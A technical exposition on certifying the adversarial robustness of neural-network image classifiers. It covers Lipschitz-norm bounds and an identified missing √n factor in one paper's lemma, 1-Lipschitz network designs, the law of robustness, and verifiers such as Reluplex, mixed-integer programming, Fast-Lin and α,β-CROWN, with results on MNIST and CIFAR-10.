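Yu and Gao (2020), in *Improve the Robustness and Accuracy of Deep Neural Network with L2,∞ Normalization*, applied this approach to a real classification task, distinguishing the zeros and ones of MNIST. (Both later worked on the paper about parameter attacks that supplied the definition of the robustness radius.) Their network has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 784 ReLU units and two output scores. During training, they keep the Euclidean length of every row of both weight matrices at or below c. They measure robustness by the average L2 radius over the training images, counting the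 radius as zero for misclassified images.

Their theorem bounds this average from below using only three numbers: the limit c, the accuracy γ on the training images and the average training loss. The loss is the cross-entropy, which for two classes and a margin T equals ln(1 + e^(−T)). It is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 when the classes tie (T = 0) and approaches zero as T grows. The argument has four steps.

1. A lemma states that an input change of length t changes each score by at most c²t. The margin then changes by at most 2c²t, so a correctly classified sample with margin T has a radius of at least T/(2c²).
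2. For every T, ln(1 + e^(−T)) ≥ ln 2 − T/2. A small loss therefore requires a large margin.
3. Adding this up over the correctly classified images, which are at least a share γ of the total, shows that their margins sum to at least 2(γ·ln 2 − loss) per training image.
4. Dividing by 2c² gives an average radius of at least (γ·ln 2 − loss)/c².

Yu and Gao trained two such networks. With c = 0.2, the accuracy was 99.96% and the loss was 0.3097, and they list a "robustness radius" of 9.579. With c = 0.3, the accuracy was 99.94%, the loss was 0.2945, and the listed radius was 4.424.

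These radii are calculated from the formula, not measured on the networks. For the first network, the formula gives (0.9996 × 0.6931 − 0.3097)/0.04 = 9.579. For the second, the same calculation with 0.09 in the denominator gives 4.4248, which matches the listed value up to rounding in the last digit.

### The missing factor of 28

The lemma in the first step is false. If each row of the hidden layer has length at most c, an input change of length t moves each hidden unit by at most ct. But if all n hidden units move by ct, the hidden layer moves by √n·ct. The output row can multiply this by up to c, so the correct limit for the change in a score is √n·c²t.

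A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough for a counterexample. Let both hidden units have weights (c, 0), and let one score have weights (c/√2, c/√2) on them, so that all three rows have length c. Where both units are active, raising x₁ by t raises each unit by ct. The score then rises by 2 × (c/√2) × ct = √2·c²t, which exceeds the lemma's bound of c²t. With n identical hidden units and output weights of c/√n, the score rises by √n times the bound, so no correction factor smaller than √n would make the lemma true for all weights.

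For 784 hidden units, √n is 28, and dividing by it reduces 9.579 to 0.34 and 4.424 to 0.16. The rest of the argument is sound, though it gives a slightly weaker bound than it could. Replacing the second step with Jensen's inequality, which uses the curvature of the loss function, would raise the corrected values to 0.45 and 0.21.

The corrected numbers are still lower bounds. A hidden layer with c = 0.2 reaches the full stretching factor of 28 × 0.2 = 5.6 only if all 784 rows have length 0.2 and are parallel, which training is unlikely to produce. Computing the spectral norm of the trained matrix would probably give a larger certified radius.

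Yu and Gao include the missing factor of √n elsewhere in their paper, in an earlier lemma about products of matrices and in a step of their proof for deeper networks. The error is in the October 2020 preprint. This criticism may not apply to the journal version, *Improve Robustness and Accuracy of Deep Neural Network with L2,∞ Normalization* (Yu and Gao, 2023).

### Robust spheres of different classes cannot overlap

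A simple geometric argument also casts doubt on the value 9.579, without any reference to the weights. Let x and x′ be samples with different correct labels and radii r and r′. If r + r′ were larger than the distance between them, some point on the line from x to x′ would lie in a robust sphere of each sample and would need to have both labels. Therefore

r + r′ ≤ ‖x − x′‖.

Averaging this over all pairs of a zero and a one shows that the mean radius of the zeros plus the mean radius of the ones is at most D, the mean distance between a zero and a one. The MNIST training set has 5,923 zeros and 6,742 ones. Ones make up 53% of these images, so the average radius over all of them is at most 0.53·D. An average of 9.579 would require D to be at least about 18.

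MNIST zeros and ones are probably less than 18 apart in L2 distance. Pixel values are never negative, so the squared distance between two images is at most the sum of their squared lengths. The pixel mean and standard deviation commonly used to normalize MNIST are 0.1307 and 0.3081, which give an average squared length of 784 × (0.1307² + 0.3081²) ≈ 88. Two typical images are therefore at most √176 ≈ 13 apart. To be 18 apart, zeros and ones would need almost twice the squared length of a typical digit, but a one uses less ink than most digits.

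This estimate is rough because the pixel statistics cover all ten digits, but it suggests that no classifier of these images, however trained, could have an average radius of 9.579. The second value, 4.424, passes the test because it requires a mean distance of only 8.3. It could be true of the network even though the proof doesn't establish it.

### Why the bound shrinks with depth

Products of norms get much worse in deep networks. Suppose a network has k weight matrices and n units in each hidden layer, and all rows have length at most c. Each hidden layer can stretch a change by √n·c and the last layer by c, so the limit on the change in a score is n^((k−1)/2)·c^k. (Yu and Gao's theorem for deep networks has the exponent k/2 − 1 for n, which is again short by one factor of √n.)

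With n = 784 and c = 0.2, each additional hidden layer divides the certified radius by 5.6 if the margins stay the same. Using ten hidden layers instead of one would reduce the radius from 0.34 to about 0.00000006. Setting c below 1/28 would prevent this decrease, but the margins would then tend to shrink, because each layer would pass on only a fraction of the difference between two inputs.

*Parseval Networks* (2017) likewise notes that a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth. The product of the layers' norms can grow this way even when the true constant does not. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1/10, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave positive inputs unchanged, so the pair's true constant there is 1, but each layer has norm 10, so the product is 100. For ten such pairs in a row, the true constant on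 positive inputs is still 1, while the product is 10²⁰.

### Using only the slopes near the sample

A slope matters only if the path from the sample to a failure can reach it. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, therefore bound the slope inside a ball around the sample instead of everywhere. Let g_j be the gap between the correct class and the wrong class j, and let K_j(R) be the largest dual norm of the gradient of g_j within distance R of x₀. Their guarantee is

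r(x₀) ≥ max over R > 0 of min{ R, min over j of g_j(x₀)/K_j(R) }.

The formula includes the inner R because K_j(R) bounds slopes only inside the ball. A small ball gives small slopes but limits the certificate to its own radius, and a large ball may include steep regions. The formula uses the R that gives the largest certified radius. Hein and Andriushchenko state it for differentiable classifiers. For a ReLU network, K_j(R) is the largest slope among the linear regions that the ball meets.

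In the two-neuron network under L∞, a ball of radius less than 0.5 contains only the slope 1, so it certifies a radius of up to 0.5. Balls with radii between 0.5 and 1 also contain the slope 3, and 3/3 = 1, so they certify up to 1. Balls with radii above 1 also contain the slope 4, so they certify only 3/4. The local guarantee is therefore 1, compared with 0.75 from the largest slope anywhere and a true radius of 1.5. Under L1 and L2 the local guarantee is no better than the global one, because a ball as large as the global certificate already touches the steepest region.

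Adding up the slopes along the way gives a still better bound. Under L∞ the margin falls by at most 0.5 over the first half unit and by at most 1.5 over the next half unit. That leaves a margin of at least 1. Falling at a rate of at most 4, it lasts for at least another 0.25, so the certified radius is 1.25.

K_j(R) is hard to find. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) recommends local bounds because the slopes near a sample may be much smaller than the global constant. But in a large network a ball can intersect an enormous number of linear regions, so a program that samples gradients in the ball may miss the steepest one and overstate the radius. A proof needs an upper bound on the size of every gradient in the ball.

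### Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant

Another way to avoid loose bounds is to design the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known and small. Most designs use layers that are 1-Lipschitz under L2, so they never increase the L2 distance between two inputs. The whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, however deep it is, and running it once gives a certified radius of M(x₀)/√2.

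Brau and colleagues show the effect on one image from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary deep network has a margin of 10.2 at this image, but the margin reaches zero only about 0.07 away. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

Orthogonal matrices work particularly well as weights because they preserve the length of every vector. If every layer preserves lengths, the product of norms is no longer a loose bound. There are several ways to obtain such weights.

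- *Parseval Networks* used a penalty that pulls each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, although the result is only approximately orthogonal.
- Other designs compute the weights from free parameters with a formula that always yields a matrix of norm at most 1.
- Some recent designs start with orthogonal matrices and use training steps that keep them orthogonal.

Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm also works, but the usual algorithm for computing this norm approaches it from below. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping the algorithm early makes the certified radius too large. Rounding errors can have the same effect.

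ReLU fits poorly into this scheme. The function |x| never changes faster than x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the product of the two layers' norms is then 2, whichever of the three norms is used. Many 1-Lipschitz networks therefore use other functions, such as sorting pairs of numbers or taking absolute values. Brau and colleagues report a proof that ReLU also suffices if the layers have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The attention layers of transformers are a bigger problem because the standard version has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

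*Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) replaces the weighted sum in each unit with the L∞ distance between the unit's input and a stored vector. By the triangle inequality, this distance never changes by more than the input does, so the certified radius is half the margin. With a small conventional network on top of such layers, 93.09% of MNIST test images were classified correctly with a certified L∞ radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the share was 35.42% at a radius of 8/255.

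*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified L2 accuracies in its comparison for most radii. Its network uses orthogonal matrices, image shifts and absolute values. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size, which is a lower bound on adversarial accuracy. BRONet dates from 2025 and AOL from 2022. The networks in the last two rows were also trained on computer-generated images.

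| Network | Plain accuracy | L2 radius 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, extra images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

AOL has the lowest plain accuracy but beats the newer networks at the largest radius if none of them has extra images.

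These radii are small. By the norm inequalities, they guarantee L∞ radii of only about 0.65, 1.3 and 1.9 brightness levels.

On ImageNet, LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, compared with 37.6% for BRONet and 40.7% for BRONet with extra images. Hu and colleagues trained a separate version of LipNeXt for a radius of 1. Its certified accuracy is 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an older network, but its plain accuracy is 41.0%, compared with 57.0% for the version for the smaller radius.

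### The law of robustness

A network that fits its training data cannot have an arbitrarily small Lipschitz constant. In 2020, Sébastien Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj conjectured that if a network with one hidden layer of m units fits n randomly labelled points on a unit sphere, its L2 Lipschitz constant is at least about √(n/m). They called this the "law of robustness". If it holds, keeping the constant from growing with n would require roughly one hidden unit per data point, which may be far more than the network needs just to fit the labels.

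Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, proved the conjecture for networks with bounded weights. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, removed the restriction on the weights for ReLU and other piecewise linear functions, but his bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. The main step of his proof shows that a small Lipschitz constant limits how sharply the function can bend at each boundary between linear regions, whatever the weights. For deeper networks, the size of the weights matters. Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a general version of the law for networks with weights of limited size, and they constructed networks with one more layer and unbounded weights that violate it.

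If a network has a single score and fits labels of +1 and −1 exactly, its global certificate gives a radius of 1 divided by the Lipschitz constant at each training point. The law therefore limits this radius to the order of √(m/n). Quadrupling the data with the same number of hidden units halves this limit.

The law does not limit the robustness radius in the same way. The steepest slope may lie far from most samples, in which case a local certificate can be much larger than the global one. Real labels are also not random. Zeros and ones are easy to tell apart, and a network that learns the difference does not need to memorize each image.

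The proven constants are small as well. In Husain and Balle's theorem, √(n/m) is multiplied by about 0.007 and divided by the limits on the weights. If these limits multiply to 1, the theorem guarantees a Lipschitz constant above 1 only when there are more than about 20,000 data points per hidden unit. Their bound for deeper networks falls exponentially with the number of layers. Deep networks might therefore be able to fit the data with a small Lipschitz constant, but the bound does not show that they can.

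Experiments with larger networks are compatible with the law but do not test it. On 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues widened LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, and certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Plain accuracy also rose, from 40.5% to 51.7%, so much of the gain may come from better classification. On CIFAR-10 without extra images, a network with four times as many parameters had lower certified accuracy at the largest radius, 43.3% compared with 45.9%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small data set.

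## Small MNIST classifiers: computing the radius with a verifier

Unlike the product of norms, which uses only the size of the weights, a verifier uses the weights themselves. Given a network and a ball around a sample, it proves that the ball contains no adversarial example, finds one, or runs out of time. Running it on balls of different sizes narrows down the robustness radius. Researchers have computed exact distances to the nearest adversarial example this way for small MNIST classifiers since the late 2010s, although a single image could take hours.

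### From yes-or-no answers to a radius

If a ball contains no adversarial examples, neither does any smaller ball around the same sample. As the radius grows, the correct answer therefore changes from "safe" to "unsafe" only once, at the robustness radius, and bisection finds this radius.

1. Start with a safe lower bound, for which 0 will do, and use the distance to any adversarial example as the upper bound.
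2. Run the verifier on the ball whose radius is halfway between the two bounds.
3. If the verifier proves the ball safe, raise the lower bound to its radius. If it finds an adversarial example, lower the upper bound to the distance of that example.
4. Repeat until the bounds differ by no more than the desired precision δ.

Each answer at least halves the gap between the bounds, so a starting gap of g shrinks to δ or less after at most log₂(g/δ) queries, rounded up. Under L∞, two images with pixel values from 0 to 1 are never more than 1 apart, so 10 queries are enough to find the radius to within 0.001, and 8 are enough to find it to within one brightness step (1/255). Under L2, two MNIST images can be up to 28 apart, so a precision of 0.001 takes up to 15 queries.

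For example, an attack on the two-neuron network, whose L∞ radius is 1.5, might find the adversarial example (−1.9, 1.9). The verifier then proves the balls of radius 0.95 and 1.425 safe, finds adversarial examples in the balls of radius 1.6625 and 1.54375, and proves the ball of radius 1.484 safe. If the examples it finds lie on the surfaces of the balls, these results show that the network's radius is between 1.484 and 1.544.

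If the verifier times out, neither bound changes. Timeouts can easily happen in the last few queries, because balls slightly smaller than the robustness radius tend to be hard to verify. Troxell and colleagues use such balls to test verifiers for this reason.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call a verifier complete if it reaches a definite answer for every ball given enough time. An incomplete verifier may fail to prove that a safe ball is safe, however long it runs. Bisection converges to the robustness radius if the verifier is complete, but otherwise it finds only the largest radius that the verifier can prove, which is a certified radius.

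### One ReLU unit as a mixed-integer constraint

Everything in a ReLU network is linear except the ReLU units, and there are good solvers for linear constraints. Tjeng's group describes each unit with linear constraints and one extra variable that can only be 0 or 1. Let z be the input of a unit and y its output, and suppose that z stays between l and u everywhere in the ball, with l < 0 < u. Then y = ReLU(z) holds exactly when some a in {0, 1} satisfies

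y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the second and third constraints force y to be 0, and the first then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the first and last constraints force y to equal z, and the second then requires z ≥ 0. In both cases the remaining constraints hold automatically. For the unit Q of the two-neuron network and an L∞ ball of radius 1.5, l is −4 and u is 2, so the last two constraints are Q ≤ 2a and Q ≤ z + 4(1 − a).

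A solver for mixed-integer programs can then search the ball for a point where a wrong class scores higher than the correct one. It can also minimise the distance to such a point directly, so bisection is unnecessary. The L1 and L∞ distances keep the problem linear, while L2 makes the objective quadratic.

A unit needs the variable a only if it is undecided, meaning active at some points of the ball and inactive at others. If l ≥ 0, the unit passes its input on unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, its output is always 0. Tight values of l and u therefore save a lot of computation. Tjeng and colleagues first compute them with interval propagation, which is fast, and then solve linear programs only for the units that are still undecided.

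On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLU units and balls of L∞ radius 0.1, their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. The average rose to 58 seconds when they computed l and u over all possible images instead of just the ball, and to 4,598 seconds when they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of their absolute values.

### Reluplex: splitting only where necessary

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced a complete verifier based on the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. The simplex method moves from one set of values to another until all the linear constraints hold. Reluplex does the same but, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) summarises it, temporarily allows a ReLU unit to have an output that doesn't match its input, such as an input of −1 and an output of 2. It repairs these mismatches along the way by changing the input or the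 output.

The algorithm might keep making repairs forever, so it sometimes splits the problem into two cases. In one, the unit is active and y = z, and in the other, it is inactive and y = 0. Each case has one fewer ReLU constraint. Checking every combination of states for N units would take 2^N cases, but in practice the algorithm never has to split on many of the units.

Katz's group tested the program on networks for ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The program could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could, but these were still small. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* reports that verifying a single sample could take a few hours for a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden units.

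### Hardness results

Katz's group also proved that deciding whether a ball contains an adversarial example is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A positive answer therefore has a short proof. Given a list of the units that are active at the adversarial example, checking the claim under L1 or L∞ takes only a linear program. A fast algorithm for this question would also yield fast algorithms for all other problems whose solutions are quick to check. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can answer the question for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

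As far as anyone knows, there is no short proof in general that a ball contains no adversarial example, and a proof may have to rule out exponentially many combinations of unit states. Showing that a ball is unsafe takes only one adversarial example.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* proves a limit on how closely a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the L1 radius. Unless P = NP, no such algorithm can return, for every network and sample, a certified radius within a factor of (1 − o(1))·ln n of the true radius. Here n is the number of units in the network, and o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. For 10,000 units, ln n is about 9.2. The proof translates set cover, the problem of finding the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element, into a question about the L1 radius.

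The exponential time hypothesis is a stronger assumption, which states that 3SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time in the worst case. If it is true, then for some constant c between 0 and 1, even an algorithm with a running time of 2^(o(n^c)) cannot guarantee this approximation.

The approximation theorem applies only to L1, and all of these results concern the worst case. Some trained networks with many thousands of units are easy to verify, while others with a few hundred are hard.

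### Interval propagation on the two-neuron network

Incomplete verifiers avoid the exponential search by accepting a smaller certified radius. The two-neuron network shows how much smaller it can be. Its hidden units are P = ReLU(x₁ + 1) and Q = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 1), its margin is 4 − P − 2Q, and its exact L∞ radius at the sample (0, 0) is 1.5.

The simplest method, interval propagation, computes a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs. In an L∞ ball of radius r, both x₁ and x₂ lie between −r and r. P is therefore at most 1 + r. The input of Q is at most 2r − 1, and so is Q itself once r exceeds 0.5. The margin is then at least

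4 − (1 + r) − 2(2r − 1) = 5 − 5r,

which is positive for r < 1. The certified radius is 1, compared with 0.5 from the product of norms.

Like the product of norms, the method ignores that P and Q cannot both reach their highest values at the same input. The resulting error can grow from layer to layer in deep networks.

### Replacing an undecided unit with a line

Fast-Lin, the main algorithm in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, keeps track of how units depend on the input. CROWN, a related method, does the same. Over the range from l to u, the graph of ReLU lies below the straight line that joins its two ends:

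ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

If a may take any value between 0 and 1 in the mixed-integer encoding, the same line gives the largest value of y that the constraints allow.

For Q, the ends are l = −1 − 2r and u = 2r − 1, so

Q ≤ (2r − 1)/(4r) · (x₂ − x₁ + 2r).

As long as r is between 0.5 and 1, P is always active and equals x₁ + 1. Substituting both into the margin gives

M(x) ≥ 4 − 2r − x₁/(2r) − (1 − 1/(2r))·x₂.

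The right-hand side is linear in the input, so the formula for linear classifiers applies. The absolute values of the two weights sum to 1, so moving the input by r in L∞ distance lowers the expression by at most r. The margin is therefore at least 4 − 3r. Above r = 1, P is also undecided and needs its own line, but the bound is still 4 − 3r. This is positive for r < 4/3, so the certified radius is 4/3.

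At r = 4/3, the linear expression reaches zero at the corner (4/3, 4/3) of the ball. This apparent failure comes from the line, which gives Q the value 5/6 there, although Q is 0 and the true margin is 5/3.

In a deeper network, Fast-Lin goes layer by layer from the first to the last. At each layer it bounds the input of every unit, replaces the undecided units with lines, and uses the result to bound the next layer. After the last layer, it has a linear lower bound on the margin, and it computes the minimum of that bound over the ball using the dual norm of the weights. The method works for L1, L2 and L∞ and takes polynomial time. Bisection on r then finds the largest radius for which the minimum is positive.

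A companion algorithm, Fast-Lip, computes the local Lipschitz constants that Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee requires. It handles each coordinate of the gradient separately, using the worst-case state for every undecided unit. For the two-neuron network under L∞, it certifies a radius of 1, the same as the local guarantee worked out by hand above.

### Combining lines and case splits

Splitting on both units removes all error from the lines. This gives four cases, one for each linear region. For r between 1 and 1.5, the smallest margin in each case is as follows.

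| Active units | Smallest margin in the ball | Positive for |
|---|---|---|
| P only | 3 − r | r < 3 |
| P and Q | 4 − 2r | r < 2 |
| Q only | 6 − 4r | r < 1.5 |
| Neither | 4 | every r |

All four are positive up to the exact radius, 1.5. But the number of cases doubles with each additional undecided unit, so modern verifiers use branch and bound, which splits only where the lines are not good enough.

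Suppose the verifier is checking whether the ball of radius 1.45 is safe. The lines alone give a lower bound on the margin of 4 − 4.35 = −0.35, which is negative and so doesn't prove the ball safe. The verifier then splits on Q but keeps the line for P. If Q is inactive, the margin is 4 − P, which is at least 1.55. If Q is active, the margin is 6 + 2x₁ − 2x₂ − P. Its lower bound is 6 − 4 × 1.45 = 0.2, reached at (−1.45, 1.45), where the line for P is at 0. Both bounds are positive, so two cases are enough to prove the ball safe.

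The choice of which unit to split matters, because splitting on P and keeping the line for Q works only up to a radius of about 1.44, even if the verifier recomputes the range of Q in each case. At 1.45, the verifier would have to split again.

α,β-CROWN combines lines and splits in this way. It runs on graphics processors, which can bound many cases at the same time. The two Greek letters stand for two sets of numbers that the program adjusts to improve its bounds.

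Each α value is the slope of a line below the graph of a unit that raises the margin. The program uses these lines to bound the margin from below, and ReLU(z) ≥ αz holds for every α from 0 to 1. The best slope is 1 if z is positive at the worst point of the ball and 0 if z is negative there. Fast-Lin always uses the slope u/(u − l), whereas α,β-CROWN searches for better ones. In the two-neuron network, both units lower the margin, so only the upper lines matter.

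The program uses the β values to take the splits into account. When P and Q are both active, the margin is 5 + x₁ − 2x₂. Its minimum over the whole ball is 5 − 3r, at the corner (−r, r). But for r > 1 that corner doesn't belong to this case, because P is inactive there. The program can correct for this by subtracting β(x₁ + 1) for some β ≥ 0. Since x₁ + 1 is never negative when P is active, the result is still a lower bound on the margin. With β = 1, the expression becomes 4 − 2x₂, which is at least 4 − 2r. At r = 1.8, this raises the bound for this case from −0.4 to 0.4.

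α,β-CROWN won the Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year from 2021 to 2025, as Le and Cao (2026) note in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They also report that in 2025 it solved the vast majority of its successful cases within five minutes and few more after that. A longer time limit would therefore probably not have helped much.

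### The first exact distances for MNIST

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reported some of the first exact distances for MNIST classifiers. They are of historical interest now, but they still show how exact values compare with lower and upper bounds. The paper used Reluplex on two tiny networks, one with two layers and one with three, both with 20 units in each hidden layer. The table gives average L∞ distances for 100 correctly classified test images and Reluplex's time per image on one processor core. The upper bounds come from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

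| Layers | Wrong class | Lower bound (Fast-Lin) | Exact distance | Upper bound (attack) | Time for exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Runner-up | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.044 | 134 seconds |
| 2 | Random | 0.031 | 0.078 | 0.081 | 38 seconds |
| 2 | Least likely | 0.045 | 0.117 | 0.122 | 360 seconds |
| 3 | Runner-up | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.048 | 4.7 hours |
| 3 | Random | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.081 | 11.6 hours |
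| 3 | Least likely | 0.030 | 0.104 | 0.112 | 12.6 hours |

Each exact distance is for one chosen wrong class, and another wrong class may be closer, so the average robustness radius is at most 0.041 for the first network and 0.042 for the second.

The attack came much closer to the exact distances than the lower bounds did. Its distances were 4% to 19% too large. Those from Fast-Lin were too small by a factor of 2.2 to 3.4, but Fast-Lin took only 3 to 7 milliseconds per image. Adding another layer of 20 units increased Reluplex's running time from minutes to hours.

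Reluplex could not handle the larger networks in the paper. For a three-layer network with 1,024 units in each hidden layer, the average distance to the runner-up class is between 0.018, the lower bound from Fast-Lin, and 0.104, the upper bound from the attack. The product of norms gives a lower bound of 0.00004 for the same network.

Tjeng and colleagues used their mixed-integer method to compute exact distances for the same two small networks, 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They also confirmed that the incomplete methods give loose lower bounds on such networks. Under L∞, even the best lower bound was less than half the exact value.

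### Exact adversarial accuracy

Adversarial accuracy at a fixed ε takes less computation than the radius because it needs only one query per image. Tjeng's group was the first to determine adversarial accuracy exactly for MNIST classifiers under L∞. The four networks in the next table all have two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units. Each was trained to be provably robust at the ε in its row. The adversarial error is 100% minus the adversarial accuracy.

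| ε | Plain error | Adversarial error found by attack | Exact adversarial error | Earlier proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

The attack, projected gradient descent, changes an image step by step in the direction that makes a wrong label more likely. At ε = 0.1 it missed adversarial examples for 0.3% of the images, but at ε = 0.4 it missed them for almost 10%. It failed most often when the nearest adversarial example was almost ε away. So a network could look robust in such a test because many of its radii are slightly below ε.

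### Why the number of units is a poor guide

A mixed-integer verifier's running time depends much more on the number of undecided units than on the total number of units. The table shows averages per image for five of the MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. "Provable training" means training that minimises a proven upper bound on the loss within the ball.

| Network and training | ReLU units | Undecided units | Time |
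|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, provable training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 seconds |
| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 seconds |
| Large convolutional, provable training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 seconds |
| Two layers of 200 units, trained on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 seconds |
| One layer of 500 units, a different provable training | 500 | 298 | 312 seconds |

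The first two networks have the same architecture, yet one took almost 40 times as long to verify as the other. The network with 500 units took longest, and the verifier reached its 20-minute limit on 16% of the images. Tjeng and colleagues made this network easier to verify by setting the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second to zero. Timeouts fell to 3% of the images, and the plain error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

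The largest network they verified had 107,496 ReLU units and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. Training had made it easy to verify. At ε = 8/255, it had an average of 1,906 undecided units, and the verifier reached its time limit for only 0.31% of the images. But the network misclassified 73% of the test images even without an attack.

Larger balls leave more units undecided, so queries at large radii are harder to settle by proof. A network may be easy to verify at the ε used in training and hard just above it. The small convolutional network with provable training was trained at ε = 0.1, and its number of undecided units rose sharply once ε exceeded about 0.102.

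### Reusing work between queries

Bisection runs the verifier about ten times on the same network and image, and ordinary verifiers start from scratch each time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for reusing results from earlier queries in later ones. The paper tests it on three applications, the first of which is computing the robustness radius.

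Whenever branch and bound rules out a case, the program records the combination of unit states that defines it. This combination is called a conflict, meaning that no point in the ball with these unit states has a wrong label. A conflict for one ball also holds for every smaller ball around the same sample, because the smaller ball contains no new points, but it may not hold for a larger ball.

For example, in the bisection for the two-neuron network, the query at radius 1.6625 ends with an adversarial example at which only Q is active. If the verifier has already ruled out all points with P active, it records this as a conflict. The next two queries, at 1.54375 and 1.484, cover smaller balls, so they can skip those points. Conflicts recorded at 0.95 or 1.425 don't help with these two queries because they were established only for balls smaller than the ones now being searched.

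A SAT solver, a separate program for logical formulas, records the conflicts. It can reject a case that contains a recorded combination and derive the states of further units. For example, if a conflict shows that two particular units can't both be active, and one of them is active in the current case, the other must be inactive, which gives the verifier another constraint.

Elsaleh's group added the method to Marabou, a complete verifier, and tried to compute the radius of 1,000 MNIST test images to within 0.001. The network had two layers of 256 units and came from a VNN-COMP benchmark. The average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, which is a speed-up of 1.35. The number of images whose radius the program determined before the time limit rose from 160 to 185. (The speed-up of 1.9 in the paper's abstract comes from a different application, in which the verifier divides a difficult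 input region into smaller ones.)

So even with the new method, the program failed to determine the radius to within 0.001 for more than four fifths of the images, on a network with about 500 units. The wider bounds it found for those images may still be useful. A faster verifier might do better. Elsaleh and colleagues tested only Marabou, but they say their method would work with any verifier based on branch and bound.

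### How much the radius depends on the random seed

A random seed fixes the random choices made in training a network, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in the seed, and stopped each when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per query. They repeated the experiment with networks that recognise frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. The table gives the share of images that the verifier proved robust under L∞.

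| Images | ε | Average share proved robust | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The MNIST networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, about 1/500 of the standard deviation in the share of images proved robust at ε = 0.007. Two networks with nearly the same test accuracy can therefore have very different certified robustness at a given ε.

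The radii themselves probably differ much less. On MNIST, the average share drops by about 30 points each time ε increases by 0.001, because many radii are close together. If one network's radii were all 0.001 larger than another's, its share at ε = 0.007 would be about 30 points higher. The standard deviation of 28.9 points thus corresponds to a shift of about 0.001, or roughly 15% of the radius. On the Mars images, the radii are more spread out, and a standard deviation of 6 points at ε = 0.0006 corresponds to a shift of about 0.0001, again roughly 15%. This conversion is crude, but it suggests that the large differences in share come partly from measuring robustness at a single ε where the share falls steeply.

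Le and Cao compare their standard deviations with the improvements claimed in eleven papers on certified robustness, including those that introduced LipNeXt and the ℓ∞-distance neurons. The largest improvement in each paper was between 2 and 10 points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. The warning is reasonable, but the comparison is indirect because in many of those papers the networks were trained specifically for certified robustness and tested at much larger radii, where the effect of the seed could be smaller or larger.

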